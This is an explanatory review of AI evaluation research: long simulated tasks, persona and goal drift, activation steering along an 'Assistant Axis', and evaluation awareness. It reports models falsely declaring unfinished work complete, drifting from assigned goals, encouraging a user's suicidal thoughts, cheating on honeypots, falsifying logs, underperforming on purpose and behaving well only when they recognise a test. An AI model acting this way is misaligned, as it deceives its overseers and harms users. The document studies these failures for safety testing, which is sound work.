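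### A simulated year of running a shop

Evidence from very long tasks is mostly about competence. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, had seven models run a simulated online clothing shop, where they set prices, ordered stock, shipped orders and handled returns. The models did 11 tasks lasting 30 to 45 simulated days, and a separate task lasting a full year. Their scores, out of 1, depend mostly on how much the shop earned:

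| Model | Short tasks | Full year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 0.976 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 0.971 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.496 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.783 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 0.862 |

Six of the seven models scored higher over the year than on the short tasks, some by a wide margin. But the two set-ups used different software, so this doesn't show that the models work better over longer periods. The short tasks ran in goose, an open-source agent framework that kept the full history of each task. The year-long task ran in Claude Code, which summarized older material when the history grew too long, and it gave the models a large allowance for reasoning before each action. It also had none of the scripted shocks, such as a supplier failing, that made most of the short tasks harder. Raghuvanshi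 and colleagues say that they can't isolate the effect of the software.

They also conclude that the order of the models did not carry over from the short tasks to the year. The exact order did not, but the same four models came top in both, and the rank correlation is 0.75, about the same as the 0.73 that Wang and colleagues described as a positive correlation. With only seven models, the true correlation could be close to zero or close to 1. The order of the top four over the year means little, because their scores differ by only 0.01. The part of the score based on earnings also stops rising once a shop matches the best of several simple scripted strategies, which may have hidden real differences between these four models.

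The year also revealed failures that the short tasks had not. In four of its nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash said that a background process was running the shop, then waited instead of working. Those attempts scored about 0.1 on average, while the other five averaged 0.80, well above the model's score on the short tasks. The overall average of 0.496 is far from both groups' averages. The model used a scheduling tool in Claude Code to wait, so this failure may depend on the software as well as the task's length.

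In one of its nine attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the job complete on day 185 of 365 and stopped. A 45-day task ends too early to show whether an agent will stop working after six months, no matter how many times testers repeat it. Declaring unfinished work complete may also be evidence about a model's honesty, but the benchmark counted it only as lost performance.

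## How a model's persona changes during a conversation

A model's *persona* is the character it presents, such as a polite assistant that denies having personal tastes. *Persona drift* is a change in that character during a conversation or work session. For example, a chatbot that answers formally at first may be joking with the user or describing its own feelings thirty replies later. Most short tests record only the persona at the start, so how well they predict later behavior depends on what causes drift and how soon it begins.

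### Changes that resemble persona drift

Suppose a company tells an agent to book the cheapest travel for its staff, write formally and keep every message under 50 words. If the agent starts writing like an old friend, its persona has drifted. If it starts to favor the fastest flights over the cheapest, that is *goal drift*, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. If its messages grow to 200 words but its manner and choices stay the same, it has only stopped following one instruction. If it writes more gently and books an expensive flight because a traveler's mother has just died, it may be responding well to new information.

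Early research on drift mostly concerned personas that a developer or user had assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suggested that as text accumulates, the model gives less weight to the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context.

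Leins and colleagues found that repeating the instructions left most of the drift in place, which suggests that explanation is incomplete. They tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, in which four models played students with ADHD. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. They also cite earlier findings that models asked directly about an assigned persona can keep answering correctly while their spontaneous behavior drifts away from it.

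A software fault can also look like persona drift. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that stopped answering as Paul after a series of automated checks and referred to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive checks had worn the persona away, but could not reproduce the failure in 46 attempts with the persona instructions in place. The software had sent those instructions only on the first turn of the session. When Fraile Navarro recreated this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and sessions with one automated check failed as often as those with 15.

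A reader of the conversation could not have seen that the instructions were missing. The agent could also seem to recover when it had not. Of 18 agents that went back to chatting normally after a correction, only one still said it was Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 agents whose instructions had stayed in place.

### A changed disposition or a changed context

A model's persona can drift during a conversation without any change in its disposition. Its internal settings normally stay fixed, and only its context changes, because the context includes the conversation so far. A model that is formal after two turns and chatty after thirty could have had both tendencies from the start. In that case, drift is like an if-then signature in which the "if" includes earlier turns.

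The idea of a changed disposition can still be useful if the conversation puts the model into a lasting state. Testers could then measure that state at any point and predict the next replies without knowing how the model had reached it. They would also expect the drift to continue when the user changed the subject. If each reply instead depends mostly on the content of recent messages, the drift should fade when the user returns to an ordinary request. Testers would then need to sample varied conversation histories, and knowing a conversation's length would help them little.

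The Paul experiments show how much recent content can affect an agent's persona. Without the persona instructions, the agent still answered as Paul in all 20 sessions that had just included a friendly exchange with a person. When a single automated check replaced that exchange, the agent treated Paul as someone else in 8 out of 10 sessions.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

A lasting state, if there is one, should be visible in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that shows how close a model is to its default persona. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

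1. Tell the model to play each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and ask it the same 240 questions under five different versions of the instructions for each role.
2. Discard responses that don't express the role, and average the activations over the rest. This gives a list of numbers, or *vector*, for each role.
3. Ask the same questions while the model behaves normally, and average those activations too.
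4. Subtract the average of the role vectors from the normal average. The result is the *Assistant Axis*.

If v is this axis and h is the average activation during a reply, the reply's position on the axis is h · v / |v|. The position is higher when the activations are more like those of the default assistant. Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the normal responses. In all three models, this direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other.

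The researchers then changed the activations to check whether the axis affects behavior. Pushing the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that had developed it, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing models toward the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

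### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversations move a model along the axis by having other models play users with invented backgrounds. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical talk about AI.

The models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within their normal range. They moved much further from the assistant end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

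Replies far from the assistant end tended to follow user messages such as demands that the model describe its inner experience, accusations that it was hiding behind its training, and disclosures of emotional pain. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits came before replies close to the assistant end.

The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. The evidence is suggestive, because a message also reflects the kind of conversation it comes from. A message about grief would predict a position far from the assistant end even if the previous ten turns had caused the entire shift. Sending the same message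 after different conversation histories would separate the two explanations.

The users were also language models, which can drift themselves. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examined 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages and found that an internal signal of playing the user weakened as the conversations went on. Late in a conversation, real users may therefore push a model in different directions than simulated users do.

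### What internal measurement adds to a transcript

Testers can measure each reply's position on the axis without a grader, and the position may change before the wording does. To test whether position also predicts harm, Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Models answered harmfully more often when their first reply was further from the assistant end of the axis. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in harmful answers.

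Replies close to the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones, but distance from that end did not show what kind of character the model had taken on. A model playing an angel and a model playing a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The measurement is therefore more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for judging them.

This experiment moved the models along the axis by assigning them roles, so it doesn't show how often natural drift leads to harm. The evidence that natural drift can lead to harm comes from individual cases. In one, Llama moved steadily away from the assistant end while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Preventing the activations from falling below a set point on the axis reduced the harm.

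### Asking questions on a copy of a session

Asking a model about itself in the middle of a real task could change how the task continues. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, avoid this with a method that requires no access to the model's internals:

1. Take a recorded work session and choose a point in it.
2. Copy the conversation up to that point, ask an unrelated question on the copy, and record the answer.
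3. Discard the copy, so that the question cannot affect answers at later points.
4. Ask the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.
5. Have a grader score both answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant), and subtract the score after the real session from the score after filler.

One question is about the model's favorite programming language. A model with the default manner answers that it has no personal preferences. After hours of coding, it may answer "Python" and explain why. The main results are based on five questions like this one, about coding and the model itself, from a set of 25.

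The researchers collected 57 sessions from 29 people, with between 28 and 2,484 user turns each. They tested 23 models on one long session, in which a person and Claude had exchanged 1,242 turns while the agent took 9,643 steps. Seventeen models lost at least 0.30 points compared with filler. These are the average scores of six of the 23:

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
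| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A model can lose little and still behave unlike the default assistant. Opus 4.1's score hardly changed, but it was already low because the model expressed preferences freely after filler. GPT-4o drifted by this measure but still ended with one of the highest scores.

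Claude wrote the agent's side of the session, so the other companies' models were continuing a conversation they had not written, and some of their drift may be imitation of Claude's manner. The drift was narrow. Scores on questions such as "What is your name?" barely fell, and answers to factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" were unaffected in 21 of the 22 models tested.

### Drift that starts early

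Ding and colleagues also looked closely at the beginning of the long session, using four Claude models. These are the losses compared with filler:

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
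| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to about 0.5 points, so the small ups and downs mean little. But the three models that drifted did so mostly by step 25. A 25-step test would have shown nearly as much of this change as a 1,500-step test, while a one-step test would have missed it in Sonnet 4.6.

Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had already drifted at the first measurement, and the drift declined slightly afterward. Most of these measurements used a fixed amount of text from the session, which could have hidden an effect of session length. With the full history, drift changed by 0.01 points from beginning to end (95% interval −0.17 to 0.18). This interval rules out a large increase but still allows one equal to the model's average loss of 0.165 points.

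Shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated real session, had about the same effect as the true history. The change therefore seems to come from something about real coding work in general, rather than from a relationship that builds up between one user and the model.

Comparing a long session with filler text helps to isolate that cause, but testers who rely on short tests need to know how a long session differs from an empty context. The loss was 0.68 points compared with an empty context and about 0.2 compared with filler. Much of the difference between a fresh chat and a long session may therefore come from having any long text before the question, even meaningless text.

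### How much depends on the grader

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 graded the same 190 answers. They gave identical scores 61% of the time and differed by more than one point 6% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Both sets of scores showed an average loss of 0.32 points across the models in that sample.

When effects were small, the conclusion depended on the grader. Five graders scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers from the full set of sessions, and their average losses ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so they disagreed about whether the model had drifted. All five agreed that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Among models tested in September 2026, the main grader's scores fell by 1.20 points for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. One model's results therefore predict another's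 poorly, even when both models come from the same company.

### Resetting the persona

An exchange of about 78 tokens largely reversed the drift. It contained an example of a terse reply and a reminder that the model was an AI without aesthetic preferences. In ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91.

The reminder nearly gives away the right answer to a question about favorites, so the higher score is weaker evidence of a restored persona than it seems. But exchanges with the same structure about unrelated topics, such as converting units, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16. If a short, unrelated exchange can undo part of the drift, the drift is probably a response to the current context rather than a deep change in the model.

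Pushing activations toward the assistant end of the Assistant Axis was less successful. When Ding and colleagues did this in Qwen 3 32B, the model's position on the axis recovered, but its answers did not become more like the default assistant's. The intervention changed only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to limit activations in several layers at once to get a useful effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a normal internal reading as proof of normal behavior.

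None of these questions tested whether a model would do harm, and a model that says it likes Python may be no more likely to delete a user's files. The clearest practical problem was that four Claude models followed an instruction to output a single command, with no introduction, 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler.

### Agents that depart from their goal

Goal drift is easier to connect to consequences, because researchers can measure what an agent does with money or tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news articles and emails that pressured it to pursue the other goal, without ever ordering it to switch.

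The main drift score measures how far this pressure lowers the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the models' final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions completely reduced drift substantially.

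In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then restored the user messages but replaced the agent's replies and actions with nonsense, and drift rose as the number of nonsense replies grew. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior. The evidence is limited because an agent that copies nonsense fails to invest and so gets a high drift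 score, even if it has not adopted the other goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that models released in 2025 showed almost no drift under the original pressure over 30 steps of the same simulation, while the older GPT-4o mini did drift. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its history in their context.

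Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but often failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. For most of these models, a clean run from an empty history was therefore a poor predictor of behavior after a history that already contained drift.

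A short test of how well models obey the system prompt did not predict which ones would inherit drift either. Menon and colleagues gave the models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. Qwen followed the system prompt more often than the Gemini models did, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

All the takeovers under pressure used a single GPT-4o mini history, so another history might have had a different effect. The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients by insurance status despite pressure to rank them by medical need, only Qwen drifted notably after a similar takeover. Some apparent drift was confusion about the task, since GPT-5-mini struggled to recover until the instructions made clear that it had to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held.

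### Where long conversations end up

When two copies of a model talk to each other without a task, conversations with many different openings can settle into the same way of talking, called an *attractor state*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an example that Anthropic described in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, an end state that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

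Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted every reply into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and found that when a model debated itself, its endpoints (the points where its debates finished) tended to fall in a region of their own. For each model, they divided the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own endpoints. The ratio was above 1 for every model, which they took as evidence that the regions were separate.

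That threshold is too low. The average squared distance between two groups of points includes the spread within both groups, so the score can never be below 1. Two models with identical end regions would score 2, and only four of the eight models scored above 2. Repeated debates, which ended in similar places, are better evidence, as are differences in style. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did.

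The partner also affected where a model ended up. When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. If a tester uses one model to play every user, the results may therefore reflect that model's influence as well as the tested model's behavior.

A model that drifts into an unusual state does not necessarily become dangerous. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let models talk to themselves for 60 messages and then gave them safety tests. Several models reached the "spiritual bliss" state, and their answers afterward were the safest overall. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models far from their default persona gave more harmful answers, though those models had been playing assigned roles. Testers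 therefore have to measure safety separately after each kind of drift.

### Choosing where to take a sample

Longer conversations often contain more failures, but these experiments suggest that the topic and the point at which testers take a sample can matter more than its length. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies at these invented rates:

| | First reply | Tenth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.1% | 0.1% |
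| Emotional support | 0.1% | 4% |

The tenth reply would be harmful in about 40 of 1,000 emotional chats, compared with about one of 1,000 coding chats. The first reply would be harmful in about one of 1,000 emotional chats. Testers would therefore miss the problem if they only made the coding chats longer or collected more first replies from emotional chats.

Testers can also append the same request to copies of several recorded conversations, including one in which another model behaved badly, and see which conversations change the response.

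A copied conversation history cannot show how the tested model would have steered the conversation itself, so some tests still have to run from beginning to end. Testers should also continue the original task on some copies instead of asking about the model's preferences, because the model's answers about its persona can stay the same while its behavior changes. Each copy has to include the instructions the software sends at that point, which may not appear in the visible conversation.

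## What happens when the model recognizes a test

Even a test with realistic length, tools and history can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and measure three different things under that name: whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it says unprompted that it is being tested, and whether recognizing a test changes its behavior.

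A model can mention being tested more often without being noticeably better at telling tests from real use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models to sort situations into tests and real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models.

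A model can also represent the difference between tests and real use internally without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern in the activations of six open models that separated test prompts from real users' messages better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign that the model recognized the test, and the strength of the pattern hardly predicted which answers did show one. With so few such answers, a real relation between the pattern and signs of recognition would have been hard to detect. The pattern may also partly reflect differences in subject and style between honesty-test questions and users' messages.

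### Masked and finkish dispositions

Philosophers have terms for dispositions that a test fails to reveal. A disposition is *masked* when something keeps it from showing, as when packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. A *finkish* disposition disappears under the conditions that would otherwise reveal it. In an example based on C. B. Martin's work, a device cuts the current in a live wire the instant a conductor touches it, so the wire is live except when someone tests it.

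A model that never falsifies records in tests may have no tendency to do so. Recognizing the test may also mask the tendency, if the model is inclined to falsify a record but holds back because it expects someone to check. Or recognition may remove the inclination for the moment, perhaps by bringing to mind ethical rules that would not otherwise have influenced the reply.

All three possibilities produce the same clean transcripts. A masked tendency might still be visible in the model's reasoning or activations during the test, just as examining the structure of a packed glass can show that it is fragile. A finkish tendency would not be visible, because it is absent during the test, like the current in a wire that goes dead whenever someone touches it. In either case, the clean result is accurate for contexts that the model takes to be tests, but is weak evidence about p(x) in other contexts.

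### How large the error can be

The argument that recognition undermines testing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests contain cues that distinguish them from real use.
2. Models pick up on these cues, so they recognize tests more often than they suspect a test in real use.
3. Models behave differently when they think they are in a test.
4. Therefore, behavior in tests misstates behavior in use.

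The size of the error depends on four numbers. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognizes and s the share of real use that it mistakes for a test. Let a be its rate of misbehavior when it thinks it is in a test, and b its rate otherwise. If tests and real use are alike in every other way:

test rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

deployment rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

deployment rate − test rate = (r − s) × (b − a)

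Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests, never misbehaves when it recognizes one, and misbehaves 8% of the time otherwise. It then misbehaves in 0.8% of tests (10% of 8%). If it never suspects a test in real use, it misbehaves 8% of the time there, ten times as often. Testers with 300 transcripts would expect two or three cases of misbehavior. With 30,000 they would expect about 240, and their 95% interval would run from about 0.7% to 0.9%, far below the 8% rate in deployment.

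Testers could discard the transcripts in which the model mentions a test, but this works only if it always mentions the tests it recognizes. In the example, the model recognizes 270 of the 300 tests. If it says so in half of them, testers discard 135 transcripts. The remaining 165 contain the same two or three cases, so the measured rate rises only to about 1.5%. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, an analysis of 32,000 outputs from six models, gives some reason to doubt this method in practice. Test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than what the models wrote about tests in their reasoning.

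### How well models recognize tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models and people judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They used 1,000 prompts from 61 datasets, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the research. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the judge rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Both did better on agent tasks than on chats, because details such as folder structures give extra clues.

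If the ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves with the same spread, a model with a score of 0.83 that recognizes 90% of tests would also mistake about 47% of real use for tests. The deployment rate in the example would then be about 4.2%, or five times the test rate instead of ten.

Some of this ability is only recognition of a prompt's format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the chat part of the same task on 37 open models. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual messages. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well fell to about chance. This is encouraging for testers, who can change a prompt's format fairly easily, though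 most of these models were small.

Training can make models mention tests more often even when nobody intends it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) studied a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only to improve its abilities. Over that run, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning identified the test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, a researcher at the testing organization Apollo Research, describes a separate case in which researchers tried to prevent such a rise by removing examples that mentioned tests from the data for a short round of safety training. The mentions still increased.

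Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to alter that recognition while keeping the test the same. Schoen and colleagues did this by editing o3's written reasoning. According to Hobbhahn, the model acted covertly more often when they removed remarks about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such remarks from other transcripts. Neither edit changed its behavior completely, perhaps because the model had other reasons for its behavior or because the edits affected only the recognition expressed in its written reasoning.

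Anthropic altered activations instead, much as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. It built one vector from the difference between two sentences, one stating that the assistant is in a test and the other that it is in a conversation. While Sonnet 4.5 worked through a test, Anthropic pushed the model's activations away from the "test" end of this vector.

They made four vectors from pairs of sentences and took ten more from patterns they had already found in the activations, such as one for fake or suspicious content. They tried these on *honeypots*, invented scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave:

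| Test | Mentioned being in a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Ten random vectors produced no misbehavior on the general honeypots, so the increase there was probably not caused by just any disturbance to the model. This is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had a clean record on that test partly because it recognized the test.

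The experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and the 8–9% comes from the most effective of 14 vectors, whose lead was probably partly luck. The vectors may also have changed more than the model's recognition of tests. In one example, the altered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it. Anthropic suggests that the vectors may have damaged the model's reasoning, and can't rule out that some of them also represent ethical behavior. The figure could also be too low, because the model may still have recognized the test without saying so.

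Even at 9%, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the earlier Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the general honeypots. The difference was much larger for research sabotage, where Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have improved in ways that don't depend on recognizing tests. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved on tests that were indistinguishable from situations it could meet in real use.

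In a second experiment with simulated conversations, the altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognizing a test simply makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. If so, the tendency to go along with harmful requests is closer to finkish than to masked, and a search of the model's activations during a test would find no hidden bad intention.

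### Results on newer models

In November 2026, peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, described a simpler experiment with two newer Claude models. The test was a honeypot in which both often cheated by taking a shortcut. Adding one line, which stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, had very different effects:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
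|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

These results are tentative, as peralice notes, and come from only one honeypot. They also show how a model reacts when someone tells it about a test, which may differ from how it reacts when it recognizes the test on its own. Still, two successive versions of a model reacted very differently, so testers can't assume that an old estimate of the effect applies to a new version.

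*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal measurements linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But cheema found little or no information about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. This leaves b − a in the formula unknown, so nobody can use the 43% to correct the measured rate of misbehavior.

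With some models, testers couldn't reach a conclusion because the model recognized the test. Simon Willison points out that Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of extreme scenarios because the model so often said it was in a test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

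### Recognition without better behavior

A model can recognize a test and still misbehave. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies *metagaming*, which is reasoning about scoring or monitoring that lies outside the story of the scenario. The concept is wider than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason in this way during training or real use as well. OpenAI compared a version of o3 from before its safety training with the released model:

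| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misbehavior, before | Misbehavior, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On both tests, the version that metagamed more also misbehaved more often. This shows that the two can occur together, but not that metagaming causes misbehavior, because safety training changed many things at once. One reason they can occur together is that a model can correctly recognize an alignment test but guess wrongly what the test rewards. It may conclude, for example, that it should follow a dangerous instruction when the testers hoped it would refuse.

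If a model behaves worse when it recognizes a test, the test overstates how badly it behaves otherwise. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an experiment by Xiong and colleagues (2025) that suggests this can happen. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary messages, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 became about 25% less deceptive on average.

A model's behavior also depends on what kind of test it thinks it is in. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered this to 13.2%. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%, so they may have reacted to any hint that their answer mattered. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B. *Not All Eval-Awareness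 Is Equal* (2026) argues on similar grounds that researchers should report how models interpret a test, instead of relying on one overall rate of how often they recognize one.

### Suspecting a test in real use

The error also shrinks if models suspect tests in real use, because only the difference between r and s matters. In the example, the test would have no error if the model also mistook 90% of real conversations for tests. Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, considers such suspicion an acceptable by-product because the tests would then be informative about behavior outside them.

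In real use, models rarely say that they suspect a test. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These figures include only reasoning that the model wrote down and a monitor caught, so the true rate could be much higher.

Relying on suspicion also has drawbacks. If a model behaves well only because it thinks someone is checking, it may behave badly when it concludes that nobody is. It may also refuse a real request for help that sounds strange. Anthropic expects such refusals to be rare, and considers it safer for a model to question an outlandish situation than to play along with something harmful.

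### Making tests more realistic

For Sonnet 4.5's audits, in which one model invents scenarios for another, Anthropic added a *realism filter*. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.1 read each message before it reached the tested model and could reject any that hinted at a test more than the scenario required. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misbehavior by about 5%. The direction of these changes fits the argument, although the filter also changed the content of the scenarios.

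*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that small changes to a test question, such as adding typing errors or a remark that a teacher had sent it, greatly reduced recognition. Replaying real conversations makes a test more realistic still, because actual users wrote the earlier turns. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing information about particular tests from training data. The case for this is mostly conceptual so far.

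Test scenarios are harder to make realistic when the model has false beliefs about the world. Hobbhahn describes a scenario about a successor to o4-mini. o4-mini would not accept that models called o4 or o5 could exist and expected the next one to be GPT-5, so the testers had to rewrite the scenario to fit what it believed. Some models are also confused about the date, so a scenario with the correct date can look fake to them.

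A drop in how often the model mentions tests is poor evidence that these efforts have worked, because the model may still recognize tests without saying so. For example, OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 improved on the logs test for the right reasons or learned not to write down its metagaming.

The formula suggests two better checks, and passing either would be enough. The first is whether the model can tell the tests from real use, since r and s are equal if it can't. Testers could mix new tests with real transcripts of the same kind and format, ask the model which are tests, and see whether its score falls to 0.5. They should also look for differences in its activations, because a model may react to cues that it doesn't use when answering that question.

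The second check is whether recognizing a test changes the model's behavior, since the error is also zero if a equals b. Testers can run the same scenario with and without a statement that it is a test, as peralice did, and add a third version with an equally serious statement about something else. The third version would show whether the model reacts to the idea of a test or to any sign of high stakes, as Nayan and colleagues' results suggest it might.

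## Forecasts checked against real deployment

Even a realistic, sufficiently long test that the model can't recognize as a test can give a wrong estimate of how the model will behave in use. To check the estimate, a developer has to predict a number, release the model, and then measure the same thing in real conversations.

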